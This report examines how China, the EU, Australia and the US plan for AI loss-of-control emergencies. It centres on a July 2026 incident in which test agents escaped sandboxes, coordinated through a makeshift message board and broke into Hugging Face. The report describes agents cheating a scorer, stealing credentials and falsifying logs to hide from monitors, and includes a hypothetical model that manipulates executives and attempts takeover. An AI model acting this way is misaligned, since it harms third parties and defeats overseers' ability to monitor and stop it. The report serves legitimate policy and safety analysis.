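Chinese authorities first published an explicit loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The scenario appears in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The TC260 committee writes many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator.

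TC260 describes the scenario in one sentence, in which AI could acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. It comes last in a list of ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. Responders could look for parts of the scenario, such as an AI system copying itself to new computers. They could not check whether a system had become self-aware, and a system would not need to be self-aware to cause an emergency.

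The same document also uses "loss of control" in a milder sense, for AI systems in finance, energy and transport that go wrong because of improper use or an outside attack. Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of the term, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University. The glossary distinguishes between something no longer working as people intend and people no longer being able to manage it. A faulty hospital AI tool fits the first meaning, but only the second comes close to what an emergency planner would need to prepare for.

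TC260 also called for emergency plans and drills for AI incidents. But a table at the end of the framework, which matches risks with countermeasures, lists emergency response under software flaws, attacks on computing infrastructure and supply-chain disruption. For uncontrollable AI, it lists general measures, such as grading AI systems by risk, training specialists and cooperating internationally, along with emergency controls on AI used in government and critical infrastructure. The framework also advises organizations in these sectors to be able to return quickly to manual methods after an accident. Manual methods could keep a hospital running, but they would not stop an AI system that was running somewhere else.

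TC260 and China's national computer emergency response center released a second version of the framework in September 2025. The new scenario, quoted in Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, adds that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence. A sudden leap would leave emergency planners little warning. The second version also adds a principle on preventing loss of control, which Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, described as a guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

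*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the proposed countermeasures include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These controls work only on systems the operator can still reach.

The framework is also not binding, although Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States. Four months after the first version, TC260 released a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

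Unlike the scores in Britain's risk register, those grades do not take into account the chance that something will go wrong. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels, from low to extremely serious. They depend on where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The levels could help a regulator decide how closely to supervise an AI system, but emergency planners cannot use them to judge how likely a disaster is or how large a one to prepare for.

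### AI in China's national emergency plan

China has managed emergencies under a unified framework called "One Plan, Three Systems" since the early 2000s, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). The "plan" is a hierarchy of written emergency plans, from the national one down to those of local governments and companies. The three systems are the organizations that take command, the procedures they follow and the laws that give them authority.

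China's main emergency law is the National People's Congress's Emergency Response Law (*中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024). It recognizes four types of emergency: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents. It divides emergency work into four phases: prevention, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery.

China's current national plan dates from February 2025 and replaced one from 2005. Zhang and colleagues write that it puts AI security incidents next to earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics on a list of potential emergencies. This goes further than the plan's wording. In the text that Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed, AI security appears once, at the end of a long list of things for officials to monitor, which also includes weather, earthquakes, infectious diseases, food safety and unusual financial activity. The plan does not include AI security in its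 categories of emergency or assign it to a department. The term is also much broader than loss of control, since it could cover a stolen model or a data leak.

The plan makes the cyberspace authority responsible for coordinating the response to cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, so that body would be the most likely to lead the response to an AI emergency.

The province where a very serious emergency happens normally takes command first. If the emergency crosses provincial borders, the provinces respond together or the level of government above them takes over. An AI system with copies in several data centers has no single location, so the national leadership would probably have to take charge early. The plan allows for this, because the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve a new national command body if necessary.

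Officials can also requisition property as emergency supplies, which might include computers. They must raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but high-risk. This rule would suit a loss of control well, because officials might otherwise wait for proof of serious harm while the system spread.

The agency that leads on an emergency plan must rehearse it regularly, and officials who fail to hold drills can face penalties. But this duty applies only to existing plans. A general plan shown in Zhengzhou Daily leaves the details to more specialized plans, and no public specialized plan covers loss of control.

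The published text may not be the full plan. *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, the announcement from the state news agency Xinhua, describes it as the plan's "main contents". In June 2026 the State Council released another plan, to modernize the emergency system by 2030. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) summarizes its tasks as workplace safety and disaster prevention, mitigation and relief.

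### What China asks of companies, and what is still missing

Chinese companies have more detailed instructions. In September 2025 TC260 issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the country's first attempt at a structured playbook for this kind of AI. The guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and into ten categories taken from an existing national standard. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare for incidents, monitor for early signs, respond quickly and review their response afterwards.

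A company could use this playbook after a data leak or after its chatbot produced banned content, but it is less clear what the company should do if it could no longer shut down a model. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's measures so far mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. One standard seems to have narrowed during drafting. A February 2024 draft told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that replicates itself. The final version of April 2025 focuses mainly on content and requires companies to test models for 31 risks.

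In May 2026 China's cyberspace regulator and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to AsiaOne, they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Developers must improve their ability to discover, interrupt, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions.

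The other risks in that list are ordinary security problems, so the phrase probably refers to an agent that stops following instructions rather than one that nobody can stop. The guidelines could still help with precursor incidents. Chinese developers have reason to prepare for such incidents, because in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

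Zhang and colleagues argue that China has a sound emergency structure but still lacks concrete ways to carry out the prevention and warning phases for AI. They propose that developers adopt frontier safety policies, in which a company states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result would trigger action and which safeguards it would then apply. Regulators could require these tests before a model is released, perhaps using a set that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed.

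Zhang and colleagues compare these tests to the seismic monitoring that gives early warning of earthquakes. Regular testing would probably give officials more notice than they have now. But unlike an earthquake fault, a capable model might recognize a test and deliberately underperform. Zhang and colleagues warn that the policies may work poorly against the most novel threats, and that companies might report too little.

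The response and recovery phases need more work. For these, the paper suggests suspending access to dangerous models, restricting the hardware that runs them and calling in experts whom officials have already vetted. Authorities could also work with computing providers to watch for AI systems copying themselves, and hold regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses. These steps would make up much of a loss-of-control plan, but most are still proposals, and some would need legal authority. China had no national law written specifically to regulate AI when the paper came out in November 2025, and its framework and company guidelines provide a weaker basis for that authority than a law would.

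### The European Union's code and its crisis arrangements

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks. The others are sophisticated cyberattacks, the manipulation of human behavior, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

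A developer that signs the code must write a safety framework before it puts a model on the market. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the developer defines tiers of risk according to what a model can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. It also estimates when it might develop a model that passes the highest tier. The estimate could give governments time to prepare, but the code governs developers and does not assign an emergency agency to use it.

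The code also gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If copies of an American company's model were running on computers in Ireland and permanently damaged hospital systems there, the company would have to tell European regulators within two days, while California usually allows 15. Two days is still a long time for an emergency service to wait if the copies are spreading.

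Under the AI Act, the European Commission could then request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and could fine the developer if it did not comply. These powers would be useful only while the developer still controlled every copy of the model.

The EU's crisis-management rules don't mention AI loss of control, but they are broad enough to cover its consequences. The 2013 decision behind the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, through which countries send each other rescue teams and equipment, applies to all kinds of natural and man-made disasters. Its examples include technological and radiological disasters, but not AI. The Council of the EU, where member states' ministers meet, has separate arrangements for political coordination, which define a crisis by its wide impact or political significance. In the Irish case, officials could use both to send equipment to the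 hospitals and bring ministers together, but they would still have to work out who should find the copies and shut them down.

European cybersecurity law deals more directly with the break-in. The NIS2 directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The definition, like CISA's in the United States, does not require a human attacker, so cyber responders could help a hospital remove an AI intruder from its network. Stopping the AI's copies elsewhere would also require cooperation from the developer and the owners of the computers.

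### Australia and the default to cyber arrangements

*China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, 2026) is mainly about whether cyber arrangements are good enough. Open Forum reposted it as *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* and identified the writers as Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, a charity that proposes policies for reducing Australia's biggest risks. Sadler previously worked on disaster planning.

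The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework lists hazards and assigns each one designated leaders, coordination arrangements and a national plan. The cybersecurity minister takes charge of a cyber incident, and Home Affairs officials coordinate the work, following the Australian Cyber Response Plan. The National Coordination Mechanism brings the relevant people together during a crisis.

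When Grundy and Sadler wrote in February 2026, AI did not fit neatly under any hazard on Australia's list. The government had committed in its December 2025 National AI Plan to handling AI incidents within the existing framework, and officials were evaluating how AI harms would fit.

Grundy and Sadler expect that, without a tailored approach, officials could treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident because that is the closest category. Australia defines cyber incidents as events that affect the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A model that coaches someone in making a biological weapon affects none of these. Grundy and Sadler argue that the definition also doesn't fit a model that evades its operator and copies itself, since the harm comes from the model's own actions and not from a compromised system.

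The second example is less clear than the first. The cyber plan would apply if a model copied itself onto computers it had hacked, but it might not apply if the model rented servers under a false identity, because the model might not have compromised anything.

The Strategist argues more convincingly that officials would need AI developers, data center operators and AI safety experts to diagnose and respond to the crisis. Most of these people do not know Australia's emergency system, and The Strategist warns that they should not encounter it for the first time during a crisis.

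Grundy and Sadler therefore want the government to add AI incidents to the framework as a category and write a dedicated plan, much as research institutes in the United States and Britain have proposed. Officials would get to know the companies beforehand through existing forums for critical infrastructure owners. The plan would list possible responses, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service that depends on it, isolating affected systems or coordinating with the companies that supply computing power. It would also set out who can authorize each step and what else might stop working as a result. For example, shutting down a model that a hospital relied on could harm patients.

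Many of the models and companies involved would be abroad, so the plan would also need lines of communication with other governments, especially the United States. The National Emergency Management Agency would include AI in its national exercise program, with scenarios in which one incident spreads through several sectors. Grundy and Sadler also ask the government to review its critical infrastructure law to ensure that it clearly covers large suppliers of computing power for AI and that its emergency assistance provisions apply to them where relevant.

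This proposal is detailed enough for officials to start from, but its comparison with China is weak. The Strategist calls China the only country with a national-level plan for an AI crisis. The published Chinese plan lists AI security only as something to monitor. Under that plan, an AI emergency would probably fall to the cyberspace authority, which is much the same default to cyber arrangements that Grundy and Sadler criticize in Australia.

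### International declarations

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including China, the United States and Australia, also joined the EU in warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A ministerial statement from the Seoul summit in May 2024, which China did not sign, described AI that evades human oversight or replicates without permission. Zhang and colleagues note that twenty companies made commitments connected with that summit, including not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. These texts do not assign anyone to lead an emergency response. In September 2024 an international group of AI experts, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, asked governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness.

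## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and the official response

The first prominent test of these arrangements came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. The two companies contained the intrusion themselves, and no government has named an emergency plan it used in response. In October, three US agencies published advice for AI companies on handling such incidents. By December, the European Commission was reportedly preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

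### Warning signs in May and June

Most of what outsiders know about the timing comes from a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both of which OpenAI published on August 26. They trace the trouble to training runs in the spring. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of these had no internet access, but agents could fetch software from an internal server.

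On May 8 an agent could not reach the online files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried to get online through the server and failed. On May 12 another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, turning the server into a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. By May 26 agents were using the server to reach the internet.

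An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the server, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

The agents' heavy use of the server crashed it on July 4. Security staff then discovered the compromise, rebuilt the server and removed the credentials the agents had been sharing. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

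### The break-in

Agents were back on the internet by July 8 and built a new message board the same day. In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some looked on Hugging Face for material about the test.

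The agents got in by combining previously unknown software flaws with login credentials that people had left exposed online. They first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on July 11. By July 13 they had done so on 41 servers and had copied some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*.

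OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. They already had a way to produce the hidden text, but in their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

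The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had detected or handled the incident, so their work supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did but not of what its staff knew at each point.

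### When the companies and the government found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week, removed the agents from its systems and announced the breach on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know which model the system used or who was running it. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site and had reported the incident to law enforcement.

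OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems led staff back to ExploitGym. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI concluded that they were probably responsible for the breach. It said so publicly on July 21.

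Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the investigation, also reported that OpenAI realized its role only after Hugging Face's announcement. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify any.

Hugging Face had already called the FBI before receiving OpenAI's alert, according to one of Reuters' sources. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation, and the FBI declined to comment to The National (2026). OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before making its July 21 announcement, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). On July 23, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according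 to *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (Rozen, 2026).

Anthropic made a similar disclosure in the following weeks. One of its recent models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this incident and a case at Meta also happened during testing before release.

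Google also reported an escape. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the leading companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer. An earlier breakout at OpenAI in the spring led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany that went unreported at the time. According to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), the company was reviewing how it reports such cases. The Hugging Face intrusion is the best documented of these incidents but may not be typical.

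### Why this was a precursor incident

The intrusion was a precursor incident rather than a loss of control, mainly because OpenAI could still turn the models off. Its staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19 and had blocked new ones by the next day. By July 23 they reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, though they found and stopped one more version on July 29. OpenAI's list of key events includes no copying of the models' weights to outside computers, so responders did not have to search for copies.

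The damage also seems to have been far below the lower boundary of $1.4 billion set by Stix and colleagues. Much of the known cost came from investigating the intrusion, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials.

Still, some of the agents' actions would have made a worse incident hard to contain. On July 19 they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. During the earlier attack, agents had also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. An AI system that could reliably hide its actions from its monitors might keep running long after its operators would have wanted to stop it.

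OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, and the investigators could not find out why so many had stopped then. Hugging Face removed the agents' access on its side. OpenAI's shutdown a week later stopped the agents inside its own network.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that it should be a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously.

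### Which plan governed the response

The US government has not publicly named a plan, playbook or emergency declaration that governed its response. The public record shows that the victim reported a crime to the FBI, a company briefed the White House and an adviser monitored events. Hugging Face could have used CISA's voluntary playbook for AI security incidents, but neither Hugging Face nor CISA has publicly said that the playbook was used. Officials may have followed a classified plan or ordinary cyber procedures without announcing it.

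By September, Congress had not defined an AI incident or decided how companies should report one and who should investigate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). State laws did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion either.

Meanwhile, the White House was finishing the framework that the June executive order had called for on early access to models. It presented this to selected companies in early August, but did not let them scan or photograph the document. Axios reports that the final version had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release. This omission would matter in a case like Hugging Face, where the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Officials would therefore probably not have seen it under the framework.

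Asked about controls on AI a week after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump replied, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here." Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act within days of the disclosure. The bill would let officials order companies to shut down models, a power that none of the federal documents provides. According to a Reuters article posted by Lieu's office, the Commerce Department would also accredit outside auditors and create a new position to oversee AI security.

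The White House also set up an AI task force, but left CISA out of it. CISA has run exercises on AI security incidents and is responsible for helping protect critical infrastructure. If a future incident disabled hospitals or a power grid, the task force would probably need the agency's contacts and experience immediately.

### The October key practices

The most detailed official response came on October 16, when NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). *Key Practices* gives advice on incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. NIST contributed through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The federal government now prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to "AI", so the center's name does not mean that the advice covers only machines smarter than people.

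The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. It can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it does not have to affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

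This definition closes a gap in earlier federal guidance. The agencies distinguish control incidents, which originate with an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system. The new term also covers harm outside computer security, such as when an agent operates physical machinery or makes payments without permission.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking, because the agencies count those as instructed. The distinction is sound in principle, but responders may not be able to apply it in time. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it did not know whether a person had directed the agents, and it would have had to act before finding out.

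The definition covers a very wide range of severity. It could include the coding agent that wiped a company's database, the Hugging Face intrusion and a full loss of control. The agencies ask companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list incident severity scores as an area for future work. So there is no shared threshold yet for when a company's problem becomes a national emergency.

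The ten practices fall into five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and put in place technical controls; 2. Get the organization and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Check and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence; 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
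| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Share information publicly |

Under the first practice, companies would limit what agents can reach, assume that agents will often find and exploit security flaws, and build ways to cut agents off quickly. They would also watch closely for ways agents could copy model weights, which directly addresses autonomous replication. The second practice includes drills, outside auditors and a channel for other organizations to report that an agent has harmed them.

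Several of these steps relate to decisions that went wrong at OpenAI. With agreed severity scores, the staff on call might have stopped the test on June 27, or at least referred the question to someone more senior. The seventh practice applies to the decision to resume testing on July 7, since agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI has since said that it will set triggers for escalating such cases and specify who can decide to pause a system.

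The fourth practice may be harder to follow. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. They also want executives to be directly involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

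### Guidance for companies, not a plan for government

The October document covers some of what a contingency plan would, but for companies. The agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and say it may also apply to businesses that deploy such agents. Those organizations would carry out all ten practices. The government first becomes involved at the ninth, when a company notifies it.

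The practices are also voluntary, and they cannot give an agency the authority to enter a data center or order a model's shutdown. They come close to naming loss of control, by the four questions used for other documents, but they assign no government body to lead a response and leave the drills to companies. They are best understood as guidance for companies that a government plan could build on. An agency that took charge would have a much better start if developers had kept good evidence and notified officials promptly.

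On November 2, NIST published a report on its May workshop, which had drawn more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers harms from "unintended actions" as well as from misuse and malfunction, so NIST has begun to treat such actions as a separate category. Much work remains, including updating NIST's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

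In December, Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave the organizations that agents attack dangerously exposed. This is somewhat harsh, because the document tells companies to coordinate with affected parties and to give outsiders a way to report harm. But both steps work only once someone knows whose agent is responsible, and Hugging Face had to contain the break-in and start its investigation without knowing whom to contact.

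Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an openly available Chinese model on its own computers. Advice for developers would not necessarily solve this problem, but a government plan could address it in advance, for example by arranging for trusted responders to get access to capable models during an emergency.

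CISA has since issued guidance on defending against intrusions by AI agents, with an emphasis on containing them faster (Eddy, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, December 3, 2026). The guidance could help a hospital or utility protect its own network, whether or not a person had sent the agent.

### The European Commission's investigations

European officials have concentrated on whether the companies broke the law. In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews' reporting.

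Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the office could open formal proceedings against both companies that month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the decision might slip into January. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 6, the Commission was still "currently assessing" the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

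These would be the first formal cases under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but the act may not apply. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about its reach, and some argue that a research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, the act's duty to report serious incidents might not apply to such tests either, and European officials could again learn of an escape from the victim or the news.

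A successful case could push developers to contain and monitor their agents better. But it would come months after the event, and fining OpenAI would not decide which European body should act if an agent were still spreading.

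## The case for a dedicated plan and what it would contain

Supporters of a dedicated plan want governments to decide in advance who would respond if an AI system escaped human control, and what those responders could order companies to do. They argue that loss of control differs from other emergencies in who has to act, what responders have to contain and what they can trust. Officials who made these decisions only after an escape would lose time while the system spread. Since 2024, researchers have proposed most parts of such a plan, but none of the main proposals covers every step in detail.

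### Why existing arrangements might fall short

In a loss of control, a government would depend on AI developers and the companies that run data centers, whereas in a flood it can send its own soldiers, boats and helicopters. According to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the Washington security think tank CNAS, a handful of companies hold most of the expertise in advanced AI but have neither the national security knowledge nor the commercial incentive to manage its dangers for the country as a whole. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, adds that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. Without a plan, officials would have to find the right people in these companies during the emergency, and perhaps argue with them about legal powers.

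The system itself would also be hard to contain, because it could run in several data centers at once. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that ordinary cyber defenses, such as firewalls and malware detection, are essential but may not be enough. Containment could fail if the system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

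Responders might not be able to rely on their own tools, either. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose AI system does much of its research, including security research. Earlier versions of the system designed most of its safeguards, and the staff have no reliable way to check whether those safeguards work. The company's testers doubt that they could tell if the system was lying. If officials asked whether the system was under control, the staff might answer honestly and still be wrong.

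### Noticing the danger and raising the alarm

Wasil and colleagues made an early case for planning in July 2024. They borrowed their approach from fields such as counterterrorism and pandemic preparedness, where officials prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take or when they will come. They asked how well the US government could detect and respond to three scenarios: a loss of control, a foreign power stealing a powerful model's weights, and people using an openly released model to develop biological weapons.

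In the loss-of-control scenario, a developer's new model speeds up the company's AI research about tenfold. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful competitor might catch up. Soon few researchers understand the experiments, and the model persuades executives to give it more computing power. Eventually it tries to take over. Some employees were worried from the start but did not know whom in government to tell.

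Several of the paper's ten recommendations address that last problem. Officials would regularly interview researchers at the leading developers, perhaps once a month, and place inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. Staff answering a government hotline would know how to recognize an AI emergency. A new federal unit would write plans with triggers for activating them, and regular drills would test the plans. Wasil and colleagues suggest keeping the plans practical, with flowcharts and contact details for people at AI companies and computing providers.

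Wasil and colleagues also describe the first 48 hours after officials detect the warning signs. The government would halt development of the system, secure its weights and bring AI experts together with national security experts. These steps are for the period before the company loses control of the system, which Wasil and colleagues consider the best time to intervene. The steps would help much less after the system escaped, and the government would need legal authority to halt a private company's project.

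A year later, Somani and colleagues found gaps from the first warning through to the response. Experts did not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs to watch for. Detection depended on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. A model might behave differently in a test than in use, and people could modify openly released models with little oversight. There was also no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

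Somani and colleagues propose that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Governments would track computing resources, consider making incident reports mandatory and protect whistleblowers. Developers would write and rehearse procedures for escalating a warning, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. In October 2026, US agencies published key practices that turned several of these ideas into voluntary guidance but did not set a common threshold.

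*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a very low threshold for what counts as an incident. Each advanced system would have a "national security case", and any event that weakened a claim in that case would qualify. The developer would have to tell the government within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and an agency could then coordinate emergency containment.

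Under this rule, OpenAI might have had to report in late May, when its staff noticed forbidden internet access. That was about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But officials would also receive many reports of minor problems and would need enough expertise to pick out the serious ones.

### Limiting what a system can reach

Stix and colleagues focus on what people can do before an emergency. They argue that researchers do not yet understand well enough which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, so officials and companies should limit things they can already observe: where people use an AI system, what it can access and what it may do without approval. The limits would be strictest in settings such as a power grid, a military network or an AI research laboratory.

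Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether an AI system needs each kind of access, then considering every action that access would make possible. OpenAI's agents, for example, used an internal software server to reach the internet. A careful review might have caught this problem, though nobody can list everything a capable agent might do with a server.

Stix and colleagues expect economic and military competition to weaken such limits. Society would then enter what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary fault, so solving misalignment would not remove the danger. They conclude that a loss of control would probably happen eventually, because each deployment adds another chance of one.

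That conclusion depends on how the yearly odds change. If the chance were always 1 percent a year (an illustrative figure), it would add up to about 26 percent over 30 years and 63 percent over a century. If better safeguards halved the yearly chance every year, the total would never exceed about 2 percent. Stix and colleagues do not estimate these odds. Still, the case for planning does not require near certainty, since Britain prepares for a pandemic it considers far from certain.

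Stix and colleagues recommend that a society already in a state of vulnerability adopt rigorous testing, constant monitoring and emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect. They do not specify what those plans should contain.

### Containing a system that is already loose

Gruetzemacher describes the response much more fully. His May 2026 framework covers cases in which regaining control is extremely costly but possible, and divides them into adversarial and accidental loss of control. In adversarial cases, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. In accidental cases, people lose control without any system intending it. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money too quickly for anyone to step in.

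For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers that engineers install beforehand and that trip automatically. Stock exchanges already halt trading during a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Operators could reset the breakers fairly quickly, because a runaway interaction stops once its parts are disconnected.

An adversarial system would adapt, so Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly severe measures. Each further step would need approval from more senior officials and would stay in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He sorts the measures for both kinds into three classes.

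| Class | Adversarial loss of control | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the system | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1: significant limits | Shutting down data centers and parts of networks, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
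| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in several countries at once |

Class 0 measures disrupt one data center at most. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too large for them would usually involve many data centers, so moving up to Class 1 would be a large step. In one of his examples of a Class 0 incident, an agent in a data center attacks other systems through unknown software flaws, and people detect it, stop it and move later tests to a more secure environment. A very similar incident happened at Hugging Face two months later.

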